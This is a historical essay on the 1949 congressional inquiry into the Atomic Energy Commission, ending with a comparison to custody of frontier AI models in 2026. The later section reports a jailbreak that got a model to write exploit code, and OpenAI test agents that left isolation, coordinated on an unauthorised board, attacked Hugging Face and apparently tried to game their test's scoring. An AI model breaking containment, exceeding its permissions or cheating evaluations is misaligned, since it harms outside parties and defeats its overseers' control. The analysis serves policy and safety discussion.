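On 22 May 1949, four days after the *Daily News* story about the missing uranium, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused David Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. Hickenlooper had chaired the Joint Committee until January, when the Democrats regained control of Congress and Brien McMahon replaced him. The committee held hearings on Hickenlooper's charges from 26 May to 25 August. The missing uranium gave him an opportunity to make the charges, but he and others in Congress had been complaining about the Commission since the start of the year.

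### Trouble since January

Lilienthal had expected trouble. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he wrote on New Year's Day that the Commission might use up its credit with the public in "say 3 to 6 months". He thought it had failed to explain its work and to overcome irrational attitudes about secrecy.

On 11 and 12 January the radio commentator Fulton Lewis Jr. attacked David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, for clearing Frank P. Graham, the president of the University of North Carolina. Graham needed a clearance because he headed the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies. He had belonged to several organisations that critics considered Communist-influenced, and the Commission had cleared him against the advice of Gingrich, its security director, and the Roberts board, its outside panel for difficult cases.

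Senator Eugene Millikin later told Lilienthal that he did not doubt Graham's integrity but thought it wiser to refuse a loyal man access than to undermine public confidence in the Commission. His position had some merit, since the Commission might have lost the whole program to the Army if the public stopped trusting it. But Millikin's rule would have allowed a broadcaster to end a loyal person's access simply by stirring up enough public controversy about him.

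The Commission's fifth report to Congress, which Lilienthal presented on 28 January, caused more trouble. It was the first comprehensive public account of the program and included photographs of Oak Ridge and Hanford. Senator Millard Tydings complained about a picture of a model of a research accelerator, and about the statement that a 420-foot tower at Brookhaven was the tallest structure on Long Island. In March Lilienthal showed the Joint Committee that many of the photographs had appeared in print before, some of them under the Manhattan District, but the committee's response disappointed him.

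### A Communist student

On 25 April Senator Clyde Hoey of North Carolina asked Lilienthal whether the Commission gave fellowships to Communists as a matter of policy. Hoey was referring to Hans Freistadt, a 23-year-old Austrian-born student and physics instructor at the University of North Carolina who was openly a Communist. TIME reported that Freistadt had received $1,600 to study general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

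The National Research Council selected the fellows under a contract with the Commission and considered only their academic merit. The Commission said it checked an applicant's loyalty only if his work involved Restricted Data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position*. Freistadt's work did not involve Restricted Data.

Hickenlooper argued that, whether or not secrets were involved, the government should not pay people to study atomic energy if it could not employ them in the program. A private foundation, he said, could educate almost anyone it liked. The Daily Tar Heel (1949), the student newspaper at Freistadt's university, accepted that he had no access to atomic secrets but similarly asked why he held an atomic energy award if he was not going to stay in the field.

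The best reply was that the Act directed the Commission to assist private research and encourage scientific progress, as well as to run the secret program. On that view, a good physicist was worth training even if he never worked for the government. Lilienthal relied more on the danger of government interference in education. TIME reported that when Charles Elston, an Ohio congressman, asked whether he would keep a Communist in school at public expense, Lilienthal answered, "I would."

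Lilienthal soon had to give up that position. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney's subcommittee, which controlled the Commission's appropriation, also insisted that public money must not be spent on educating subversives. Lilienthal agreed to require a loyalty oath and a non-Communist affidavit from every fellow, and Freistadt lost his fellowship and his teaching job. In *The AEC Fellowships*, the physicist Szilard urged scientists to fight the affidavits, which several prominent educators had accepted.

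The affidavit was a poor security measure. It would exclude an open Communist like Freistadt, but a spy could simply sign it.

O'Mahoney wanted the FBI to check the fellows as well. On 2 August the Senate passed his amendment by voice vote, and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed the text. The amendment barred fellowships for anyone who belonged to an organisation advocating the violent overthrow of the government, or whom the Commission had reasonable grounds to think disloyal after an FBI investigation. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General decide, with no provision for a hearing.

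Oppenheimer and the other members of the General Advisory Committee accepted investigations of people with access to secrets, but they were "horrified" at extending them to students and had unanimously condemned the idea. Senator Claude Pepper warned that any senator who voted against the amendment could be accused of protecting Communists. That risk may help explain why only Senator Taylor opposed it on the record.

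By October the new rule applied even to fellows who would never see secret information, which gave the FBI more investigations to do. The Federation, a scientists' group that supported Lilienthal, had already recommended that the Commission limit its fellowships to secret work if the amendment became law. That would have spared other students an investigation but left fewer fellowships for basic science.

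### The charge and the hearings

Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican senator who had often supported Lilienthal, thought that Hickenlooper's charge was too broad but that Hickenlooper was playing a useful role. Truman thought the attack was political, because Hickenlooper faced an election in 1950.

Lilienthal saw in such a broad accusation a chance to widen the inquiry. On 25 May he wrote a statement challenging the Joint Committee to examine the Commission's "stewardship" of weapons, production, research and security. He wanted to issue it to the press, but McMahon thought the committee was the proper forum, so Lilienthal made it an open letter. It invited the committee to judge the Commission by its results and to question the scientists and industrialists who knew those results.

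Hickenlooper wanted a narrower inquiry into Lilienthal's leadership and policies as chairman. He read his questions from recipe cards he kept in his jacket, and tried to show that many separate incidents formed a pattern. After the first week, TIME wrote that he was beginning to look more like the defendant than the prosecutor. Senior Commission staff waited in their offices with briefcases full of records, not knowing each morning whether the committee would call them. Many spent their nights preparing testimony.

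Newspapers and some committee members lost interest as the summer went on. Several members left to attend hearings on the B-36 bomber. At the last session, Senator Tom Connally said the inquiry had started like a B-36 and ended up "like a single-seater".

### Staff turnover

Hickenlooper listed key people who had left the Commission after short periods and argued that good managers and scientists were unhappy under Lilienthal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) compared the rates at which people had left their jobs in 1948:

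| Employer | Separation rate, 1948 |
|---|---|
| The Commission | 36.9% |
| Federal government | 33.3% |
| Manufacturing industry | 54.8% |

The Commission's rate was therefore fairly ordinary. But these figures covered typists and guards as well as division directors, so they did not show whether the Commission was losing too many of its leaders, which was Hickenlooper's complaint.

Lilienthal's better answer was that top scientists and administrators were hard to keep in secret government work. Robert Bacher, who had just left the Commission, returned in July to defend its record, so at least one prominent departure was not evidence of discontent with Lilienthal. To prove that the other departures were, Hickenlooper needed to show why those people had left, not just list their names and dates.

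### Emergency clearances

The Chronicle (Levin) reported that on 2 June Hickenlooper said Lilienthal had given 3,280 people access to restricted atomic data before the FBI had investigated them. Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "brazen effrontery" in breaking the law. Lilienthal called the clearances "calculated risks" that the Commission had to take to keep the program moving at full speed.

Two Democrats on the committee defended the Commission. Henry Jackson pointed out that Hickenlooper had known about the practice during his two years on the committee, one of them as chairman. Melvin Price said that the Military Liaison Committee had agreed to the clearances. These were good replies to the suggestion that Lilienthal had acted alone or in secret, but they did not show that the practice was legal. The Act's emergency exception covered only the Commission's own employees, so Hickenlooper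 had a strong argument about any of the 3,280 who worked for contractors.

Hickenlooper also wanted to discuss about twenty individual cases. The committee refused to discuss them in public, though he tried to make them anonymous by replacing names with letters and leaving out identifying details. The attempt failed because the details that made someone look like a risk also revealed who he was. *Public Servant*, a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, complained that Hickenlooper had described one atomic scientist so explicitly that any colleague would recognise him.

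The committee heard these cases in closed session, and the Democratic majority found no reason to condemn the Commission's procedures. Closed hearings were fairer to the people involved, but the public could not check the finding on the charge where Hickenlooper's legal argument was probably strongest.

### Isotopes for foreign laboratories

The Commission had been sending radioactive isotopes from reactors to Norway and other European countries, where researchers used them as sources of radiation or as tracers. A biologist could, for example, add a little radioactive phosphorus to a plant's food and follow it with a radiation counter. Hickenlooper charged that the shipments violated the Act, or at least its spirit.

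Hickenlooper had some support from Lewis Strauss, who had opposed shipping isotopes abroad in one of the commissioners' few divided decisions. Nobody could make a bomb from these tracers. A more serious objection was that they could help with military research as well as medicine, and that the Commission could not control how a foreign laboratory used them.

On 13 June Oppenheimer read the committee a statement in which nine scientific advisers praised the Commission's program, according to The Charlotte News (1949). He and other expert witnesses also testified that sending isotopes abroad revealed nothing significant about atomic energy and strengthened America's international position.

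The majority agreed that the Commission had not broken the law. It noted that none of the State Department, the Department of Defense and the Military Liaison Committee had objected, and it treated Strauss's dissent as a healthy sign. This seems right, because both departments had had a chance to object and a commission whose members never disagreed would have been a worse sign.

### The Hanford overrun

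Hickenlooper's charge about Hanford was better founded. The Commission had asked General Electric to build a plant at Hanford for making plutonium into metal parts, so that production work could move out of Los Alamos. Engineers who visited Los Alamos thought they could easily turn the laboratory's method into a factory process. But plutonium is highly toxic, and the building needed an elaborate ventilation system to keep different areas at different air pressures. The design kept changing, and the estimated cost rose from nearly $9 million to over $20 million.

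Bacher reported the problem after a visit in late February 1949. Carroll Wilson, the general manager, had warned General Electric on 19 February that it was spending too fast. Fred Schlemmer, the Commission's manager at Hanford, seemed to have trouble getting information from the company. When the commissioners asked Walter Williams, the director of production, what controls existed on the spending, he had no satisfactory answer.

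Wilson sent Williams and two others to find out what had happened. They found inefficiency and confusion about who was responsible. Lilienthal concluded from the accounts he heard that the estimates had been badly bungled but that there was no scandal. Some of the blame belonged to the Commission, whose officials at Hanford and in Washington had accepted the bad estimates.

Hickenlooper accepted General Electric's explanation for the cost but rightly wanted to know how it could have risen for so long without anyone noticing. The majority admitted that far too much time had passed, but it blamed this partly on the new partnership between government and industry and expected better cost accounting to make a repeat less likely. The partnership was a weak excuse by 1949, because the Commission had been supervising General Electric at Hanford for two years.

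The Senate responded with a second O'Mahoney amendment, which it passed along with the one on fellowships. The Commission would need the budget director's approval for certain construction projects costing more than $500,000 if the project was not in the current budget or its estimated cost exceeded the budgeted amount. It would also have to explain the project to Congress, and report again if the expected cost rose more than 15 per cent above the original estimate.

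For a building with an original estimate of $9 million, the second report would have been due when the estimate passed

$9 million × 1.15 = $10.35 million

Under the rule, the Commission would have had to tell Congress about the Hanford overrun when it was about $1.4 million instead of more than $11 million. But the rule depended on updated estimates. If the local manager could not get figures from the contractor, officials in Washington would still learn of an overrun too late. Pike also warned that "clumsy handicaps" on the Commission could let countries with more flexible methods overtake the United States.

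### The missing uranium

The charge about missing uranium had done more than any other to bring about the inquiry, but it weakened quickly. The FBI reported no evidence of espionage, and Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, and Ernest Thiele, an independent expert, testified that analysts had recovered nearly all the material. Only the complaint about the delay in calling the FBI remained, and Lilienthal had admitted the delay before Hickenlooper made his charge.

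### Hickenlooper's case and Lilienthal's

Hickenlooper tried to prove too much. The Commission would have had trouble answering a narrower charge, that bad news reached the commissioners too slowly. The cost of the Hanford building more than doubled before they understood what was happening. News of the Argonne bottle and the Los Alamos theft also took more than a month to reach them. Each delay had its own explanation, but together they pointed to a weakness in how the Commission was run, which would probably delay reports of thefts as well as honest mistakes.

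Lilienthal had privately reached much the same conclusion. At the end of 1948 he worried that the commissioners did not hear about contract negotiations early enough to carry out their responsibilities. He raised this several times with Wilson and Carleton Shugg, the deputy general manager. Shugg agreed to work out a system for telling the commissioners sooner, although he said it went against his eighteen years of business experience. The Hanford overrun came to light a few weeks later, so the change came too late for the Commission to use in its defence.

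Lilienthal defended himself by pointing to the program's results. When the Commission presented its case in July, he told the committee that the agency had put American leadership in atomic weapons first. He also admitted that an operation with 60,000 people was bound to involve some "carelessness or stupidity or negligence".

James McCormack, the officer who ran the weapons division, testified that weapon production had been almost at a standstill in 1947 and was now on a stable basis. Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had surveyed Los Alamos for 18 days, said the laboratory was a very good organisation doing a fine job. Several of these witnesses worked for the Commission or held its contracts, so they were not neutral. But the number of plutonium cores roughly quadrupled between 1947 and 1948, which supports McCormack's testimony. Lilienthal could not quote these figures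 in public.

The growth of the stockpile was a good answer to a charge of general incompetence, but it had less to do with security, because a laboratory can build excellent bombs while a spy copies the designs, as happened at Los Alamos under the Army. Hickenlooper had shown that the Commission was sometimes slow and careless, but this did not prove that it had lost any secrets.

### The reports

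The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Joint Committee voted along party lines on 6 October to end the investigation. Several Republicans had already complained that a draft of the majority report was a whitewash. The final 87-page version cleared Lilienthal. According to TIME, the committee's ten Democrats supported it and six Republicans voted against it.

The majority praised the Commission for balancing "security by achievement" and "security by concealment". The first meant staying ahead by making more and better weapons and doing better science, and the second meant keeping other countries from learning what the United States already knew. The majority wrote that the program had moved far from the "bleak days of 1947", when the weapon stockpile had been almost completely inadequate. They cited the growing stockpile and the successful 1948 tests of improved weapons at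 Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll.

The minority views appeared on 26 October, took up three or four pages and included a separate statement by Representative Carl Hinshaw, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation into Atomic Energy Commission* (1949). Hickenlooper and his colleagues relied partly on secret information the committee had gathered over the years. They concluded that the Commission should have made more progress on weapons, had sometimes been leisurely and indecisive, and had administered security loosely.

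The minority thus wanted more of both kinds of security. This position was consistent, but the Commission often had to choose between the two. Ending emergency clearances, as Hickenlooper's reading of the Act required, would probably have slowed progress on weapons, which he also complained was too slow. The majority recognised this trade-off but gave less guidance on where to draw the line, since "a satisfactory balance" could describe almost any policy that had not yet visibly failed.

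The party split makes both reports less convincing. The Democrats were defending a Democratic president's appointee, and the Republicans were criticising him a year before an election. But the majority admitted faults at Hanford, which gives its other findings some credibility. The minority may have had good evidence, but its report was only three or four pages long and relied on secret testimony, so readers had little way to judge that evidence.

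### What happened outside the hearings

On 3 September, nine days after the last hearing, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected the first radioactive traces of the Soviet bomb test. By 14 September most of the officials who knew about the evidence were convinced that the Soviets had tested a bomb, and Truman announced the test later that month. The members therefore learned of the Soviet bomb after they had gathered their evidence but before they wrote their reports.

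Hickenlooper could cite the Soviet atomic test to argue that the Commission should have moved faster and guarded its secrets better, while Lilienthal could argue that secrecy had not preserved the American monopoly, so the country had to rely on achievement. The test was poor evidence about the Commission's security, because the known spies had passed their most important secrets while the Army ran the program.

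The FBI was meanwhile tracing one of those spies. On 29 August, four days after the hearings ended, it obtained the document that pointed to Klaus Fuchs, and the public learned of his arrest in February 1950. Hickenlooper had examined clearances for the Commission's employees and contractors and fellowships for students, but Fuchs belonged to none of these groups. The Commission had admitted him for his 1947 visit on British assurances, and relying on them was a bigger gap in its security system than granting a fellowship to study gravity.

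The committee could hardly have discovered Fuchs on its own. It worked from files and witnesses, and the evidence against him was in decoded Soviet cables that very few people knew about. It was much better at finding problems that showed up in dates and figures, such as an overspent building, a late report or a clearance issued before an investigation. It could also have asked how the Commission checked foreign visitors. The answer might have shown that nobody had asked the FBI about Fuchs, though it would not have exposed him as a spy.

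Members of Congress were also a possible source of leaks. In a television interview on 1 November, Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, said that scientists had developed a bomb six times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki and were making progress towards one a thousand times as powerful. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described this as top secret while complaining that scientists could not keep quiet. He later insisted that it had all been published before, which was also Lilienthal's defence of his photographs.

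### Lilienthal's departure

Lilienthal won the public argument but was exhausted by the end of the summer. Hewlett and Duncan write that he felt his whole career was in the pillory, and he hated seeing a scientist as eminent as Zinn explain the contents of a bottle to senators. They describe the Commission as "confused and cautious" afterwards. In September, when the commissioners debated how soon to announce the Soviet test, they worried, among other things, that the Joint Committee would be angry if they did not tell it promptly.

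The University of North Carolina's *Hans Freistadt* says the fellowship controversy forced Lilienthal to resign, and *Molehill to Mountain*, a historical article on the case, also links his resignation to it. "Forced" is probably too strong. The majority had cleared him, and Truman had supported him throughout. He decided to resign late in 1949, during the debate over building the hydrogen bomb, and left early in 1950. But the hearings had worn him down and probably contributed to his decision.

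Several of his colleagues left the same year. Strauss left a few months after him, and Wilson resigned as general manager effective 15 August, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress*. Pike, the last of the original commissioners, served as acting chairman. Although Hickenlooper had complained about turnover at the top of the Commission, he threatened to delay Pike's renomination, TIME reported, when the Commission was already having trouble because it had no permanent chairman.

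The effect on clearances is harder to isolate. The FBI checks on fellows came directly from the controversy. The stricter, more detailed criteria of November 1950 also followed the hearings, but by then Fuchs had confessed and the Korean War had begun, and either event could have produced them without Hickenlooper. The hearings did change what officials risked by making a mistake. They might now have to defend clearing a doubtful scientist to a Senate committee, but they would probably never have to explain refusing a loyal one.

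## How far frontier AI resembles the atomic program of 1947

The United States government owned its whole atomic program in 1947, and the handover changed only which part of the government ran it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, belongs to private companies. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train their own models and normally decide who may use them. Their most valuable asset is their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model.

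Proposals to change this differ in how much custody they would transfer. A government can control who uses a model without possessing its weights, so these two parts of custody are often held separately.

| Arrangement | Who would possess the weights | Who would decide on access | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | The company | The company, after officials have had an early look | Testing agreements with the Commerce Department |
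| Compulsory order | The company | The company, within limits the government sets | Export controls on Anthropic, June |
| Government project | The government or its contractor | The government | Only proposals |
| Return to private hands | The company | The company, perhaps under conditions | Lifting of the same controls |

### Government testing of private models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the center looks mainly for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. President Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he also promised not to burden the industry with regulation.

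President Trump's executive order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to design a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before a developer gave them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

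Tests like these can show a model's capabilities, but not how many copies of its weights exist or who can access them. The Commission had the opposite problem in 1947. It had a list of bomb parts but did not know how soon anyone could turn them into working bombs.

The word "voluntary" can also overstate how much choice a company has. That same June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and the company complied. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

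### The June 2026 export controls

The government went further with Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners, who used it to defend software against hackers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

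Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company tested eight other models, some much weaker, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the finding minor, but government testers could have checked this result by running the same models.

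For 18 days, by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic held the weights while the Commerce Department limited who could use them. As far as is publicly known, this is the closest anyone in Washington has come to taking custody of a frontier model. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

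Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for these and future models. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The two sides had already clashed in March, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after talks about using its models in warfare. The label could limit federal agencies' use of the models, and Anthropic sued. The label put pressure on the company because the government was a customer, but it did not change who had custody of the models.

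Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a transparent process. It said the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials who believe a dangerous hacking tool is in public use have good reason to act before holding a hearing, but much less reason to withhold the evidence from the company that has to fix the problem.

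A fuller return to private hands would begin with a model the government had built or taken over. Congress did something similar for nuclear power in 1954, when it let private companies own reactors under licence. But the government can shut down a reactor by withdrawing the licence. Once a company has a model's weights, the government can order it to delete them but cannot easily confirm that no copy remains.

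### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. Each also promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

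The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not give the government model weights or a say in who uses them. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board of the company that caused it.

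On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, and it will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the task force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to respond better under existing law. The task force does not move custody either, although its report, due around the beginning of February 2027, could recommend that the government do so.

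Little changed in the following two months. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which coordinates prosecutions and civil cases. By early December the companies had promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House said they wanted the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). These dates improve on Truman's transfer order, which set no deadline for the inventory.

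Some people wanted a second accord. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article from mid-November, proposed that developers spend at least 75 per cent of their computing power on serving users rather than on improving their own models. It said that evaluators "already embedded" in the companies could verify this, but the companies still had until the end of December to hire their auditors. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari had called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. A pause would stop companies from building new models but let them keep the ones they already had.

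### The arguments over a government project

People who invoke the Manhattan Project often want something short of public ownership. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AI with general human abilities, largely through long-term contracts with private companies. The order that created the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science, compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Townhall reports that developers have since committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission.

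The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control something on which other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend. In a second article, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls for the government to seize the companies without rescuing their owners.

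His argument is strongest if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks that whoever controls an "army of superintelligences" could in effect control the country. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) quotes him as calling this the most extreme concentration of power in history, even if the developers keep control of their systems. Voters cannot remove the head of a company the way they can remove a president.

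Kokotajlo proposes a milder measure, which would require large developers to slow down and shift resources from self-improving AI to serving customers and medical research. His warning also applies to a government project, because a president in sole control of such systems might be harder to remove than a chief executive who has competitors and is subject to the law.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That such calls are common does not show that they are wrong this time, especially if AI is more dangerous than earlier information technology. A better argument against government control is that a secret government monopoly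 would have fewer outsiders able to notice its mistakes. In 2026, Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. In the atomic program, by contrast, even the chairman of the Joint Committee did not know in 1949 how many bombs the country had.

Another objection is that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). This is plausible for a large, openly declared project, though a rival that feared superintelligence might also attack private laboratories.

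The atomic record gives little support to the idea that government control would by itself make AI secrets safer. The Army had wartime powers, undercover agents and remote sites, but spies still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The record is a stronger argument for public control when it comes to accountability, because Congress could make the Commission explain a missing bottle of uranium and a building that went over budget. Congress can question AI executives too, but the law does not require their companies to keep a committee "fully and currently informed".

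### Handing over between arms of one government

The Army and the Commission both answered to Truman, who could settle any dispute between them. A president can give a private AI company a lawful order, but the company can challenge it in court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's label. Its directors also have duties to shareholders, and it has contracts with customers and suppliers.

The 1946 procedure for settling disputes is therefore a poor model for AI. The Commission's experience with Groves is more relevant, because he had a reputation to protect and would have gained from his successors' failure. A company that had just lost its main product would have more reason for resentment, and the government would rely on it just as heavily to learn what was missing or unsafe. The commissioners did not ask the Army for a signed statement of what it had not counted. A government taking over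 an AI company would need such a statement even more, as would a company taking over a government model.

### Public plants and private companies

The government owned the atomic plants, so it kept the reactor and the uranium when Monsanto withdrew from Clinton Laboratories. A government that relied on an AI company's services without owning the model weights or computers could lose access to the AI if the company stopped cooperating.

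Taking ownership would be a much bigger legal step than anything Truman did in 1946. The Constitution requires just compensation for private property taken for public use, so Ackerman's confiscation would probably fail in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court also stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress, although he said the Korean War made it necessary.

The equipment also belongs to several owners. When the June controls ended, Anthropic had to restore Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. An order addressed to Anthropic alone might not secure every computer that ran the model.

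If the government bought the weights and let the companies' staff keep running the models, it would have something close to the contractor system of 1947, with the same weaknesses. General Electric's spending at Hanford showed that an owner can know too little about what its contractor is doing. Groves had also made General Electric a promise about a new laboratory, and a government could similarly take over a model without learning what its developer had promised to customers or cloud providers.

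The atomic program had no ordinary customers. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of millions of people used the model it had to withdraw, though the company had released it only three days earlier. A new custodian could pause an experiment at Oak Ridge without the public noticing, but would find it much harder to pause a popular AI model while it checked security.

### Copying without loss

Weighing uranium can reveal a theft because the thief leaves less behind. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original exactly as it was, so

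weights expected − weights found = 0

whether nobody has copied them or ten people have. The count can confirm that the owner still has the model, but it cannot show that nobody else does.

The same problem complicates an honest transfer. The Army no longer had its plutonium once it gave it to the Commission, but a developer that gave the government its weights would still have them until it deleted every copy, including backups and copies on other companies' machines. A certificate of deletion would not prove that no copies remained, just as a certificate in 1945 that an officer had burned a secret report did not prove that no copies of the report remained.

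Material accounting is therefore a poor guide to protecting weights, although it could help track the computers, since a thief needs many specialised chips to run a large model at scale. The Commission's experience with documents is more useful. Von der Luft's theft showed that good records could confirm a loss once the FBI had a tip, and the photographs from Los Alamos showed that a complete set of originals was little evidence that nothing had been taken. A custodian of weights needs records of who opened or copied them, because inspecting the weights will not detect a theft.

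Weights have one advantage over a bomb design, which Fuchs could carry in his head. They are very large. The time needed to copy them over a network is

time = size ÷ speed

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, and more than 18 days over one that carries 10 million. A guard who watches outgoing traffic might notice a transfer that slow, but would not notice an employee who remembered how to train a similar model.

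### Employees who can leave

Atomic scientists could resign in 1947, and many went back to universities, but anyone who wanted to design bombs legally in the United States had to work for the Commission or one of its contractors. An AI researcher who dislikes a new owner can go to a competitor, and some have shown they are willing to act together. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter after the Hugging Face incident, urging the industry to slow down. If a government took over a company and its model weights, many of the people who understood those weights might leave.

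The rules on Restricted Data also bound atomic workers after they left. Ordinary trade secret law gives a company some protection against former employees, but it is much narrower and has milder penalties. Congress could create a similar class of secret for AI, but companies and universities around the world have already published a great deal in the field.

Despite this difference, the case for letting existing staff keep their access during a recheck still holds. The Atomic Energy Act allowed them to keep it, but the order to Anthropic barred foreign employees immediately. Frenkel and Swanson write that the controls could have caused serious problems for the company's development work.

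Nationality is also a crude test of loyalty. Of the six established atomic spies, it would have excluded Fuchs and May, who were British, along with every loyal member of the British mission, but admitted Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer. A new custodian of AI would do better to start by investigating the people with the widest access, regardless of nationality. But a slow or unfair investigation would do additional harm today, because the people it drove away could take their knowledge to a rival developer or another country.

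### Agents that act without permission

Unlike uranium, an AI agent can sometimes escape on its own from the place where its developer meant to keep it. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' ability to hack into software. According to an August investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

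Burg and Jekielek say OpenAI had given the agents an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety rules. They describe the agents as plotting to cheat on the test. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, software in OpenAI's custody broke into another company without needing help from a foreign government or a disloyal employee.

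AI agents are the largest gap in the comparison. The Commission's security rules dealt with people who might steal or reveal something. Its investigators looked for a motive in their past, and the FBI interviewed neighbours and former employers. An agent has no such personal history to investigate. A developer can test an agent, but one that behaves well in a test may behave differently when the task or the safeguards change. The new holder of an AI program would also have to control agents that were already running at the transfer, possibly with passwords and tools that the previous holder had given them.

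The commissioners' decision to change nothing on the first day therefore needs an exception when applied to frontier AI. Leaving thousands of AI agents working under permissions the new holder had not read would be risky, even if stopping them interrupted useful work.

Other lessons from 1947 apply directly. The relaxed rules in OpenAI's test, like Wigner's uranium experiment at Clinton Laboratories, raise the question of who may waive a safeguard. A change of owner would make the answer less clear. Both the Army's compartmentalization and the isolation of OpenAI's agents needed people to check that they were working.

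In both cases, those in charge were also slow to find out. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, describes an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. News of the Los Alamos theft took far longer to reach Lilienthal. But 700 agents can do a great deal in a week, whereas a paper in a student's room stays there while officials decide whom to tell.

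## Steps for handing frontier AI from one custodian to another

A government that took over a frontier model, or a company that received one from a government, would have many of the same tasks as the Commission had in 1947. It could do them in six steps: list every copy of the weights and everyone with access, recheck those people on a schedule, assume someone has already stolen something, name one custodian for each asset, set deadlines for reporting bad news, and agree with overseers on what they may see.

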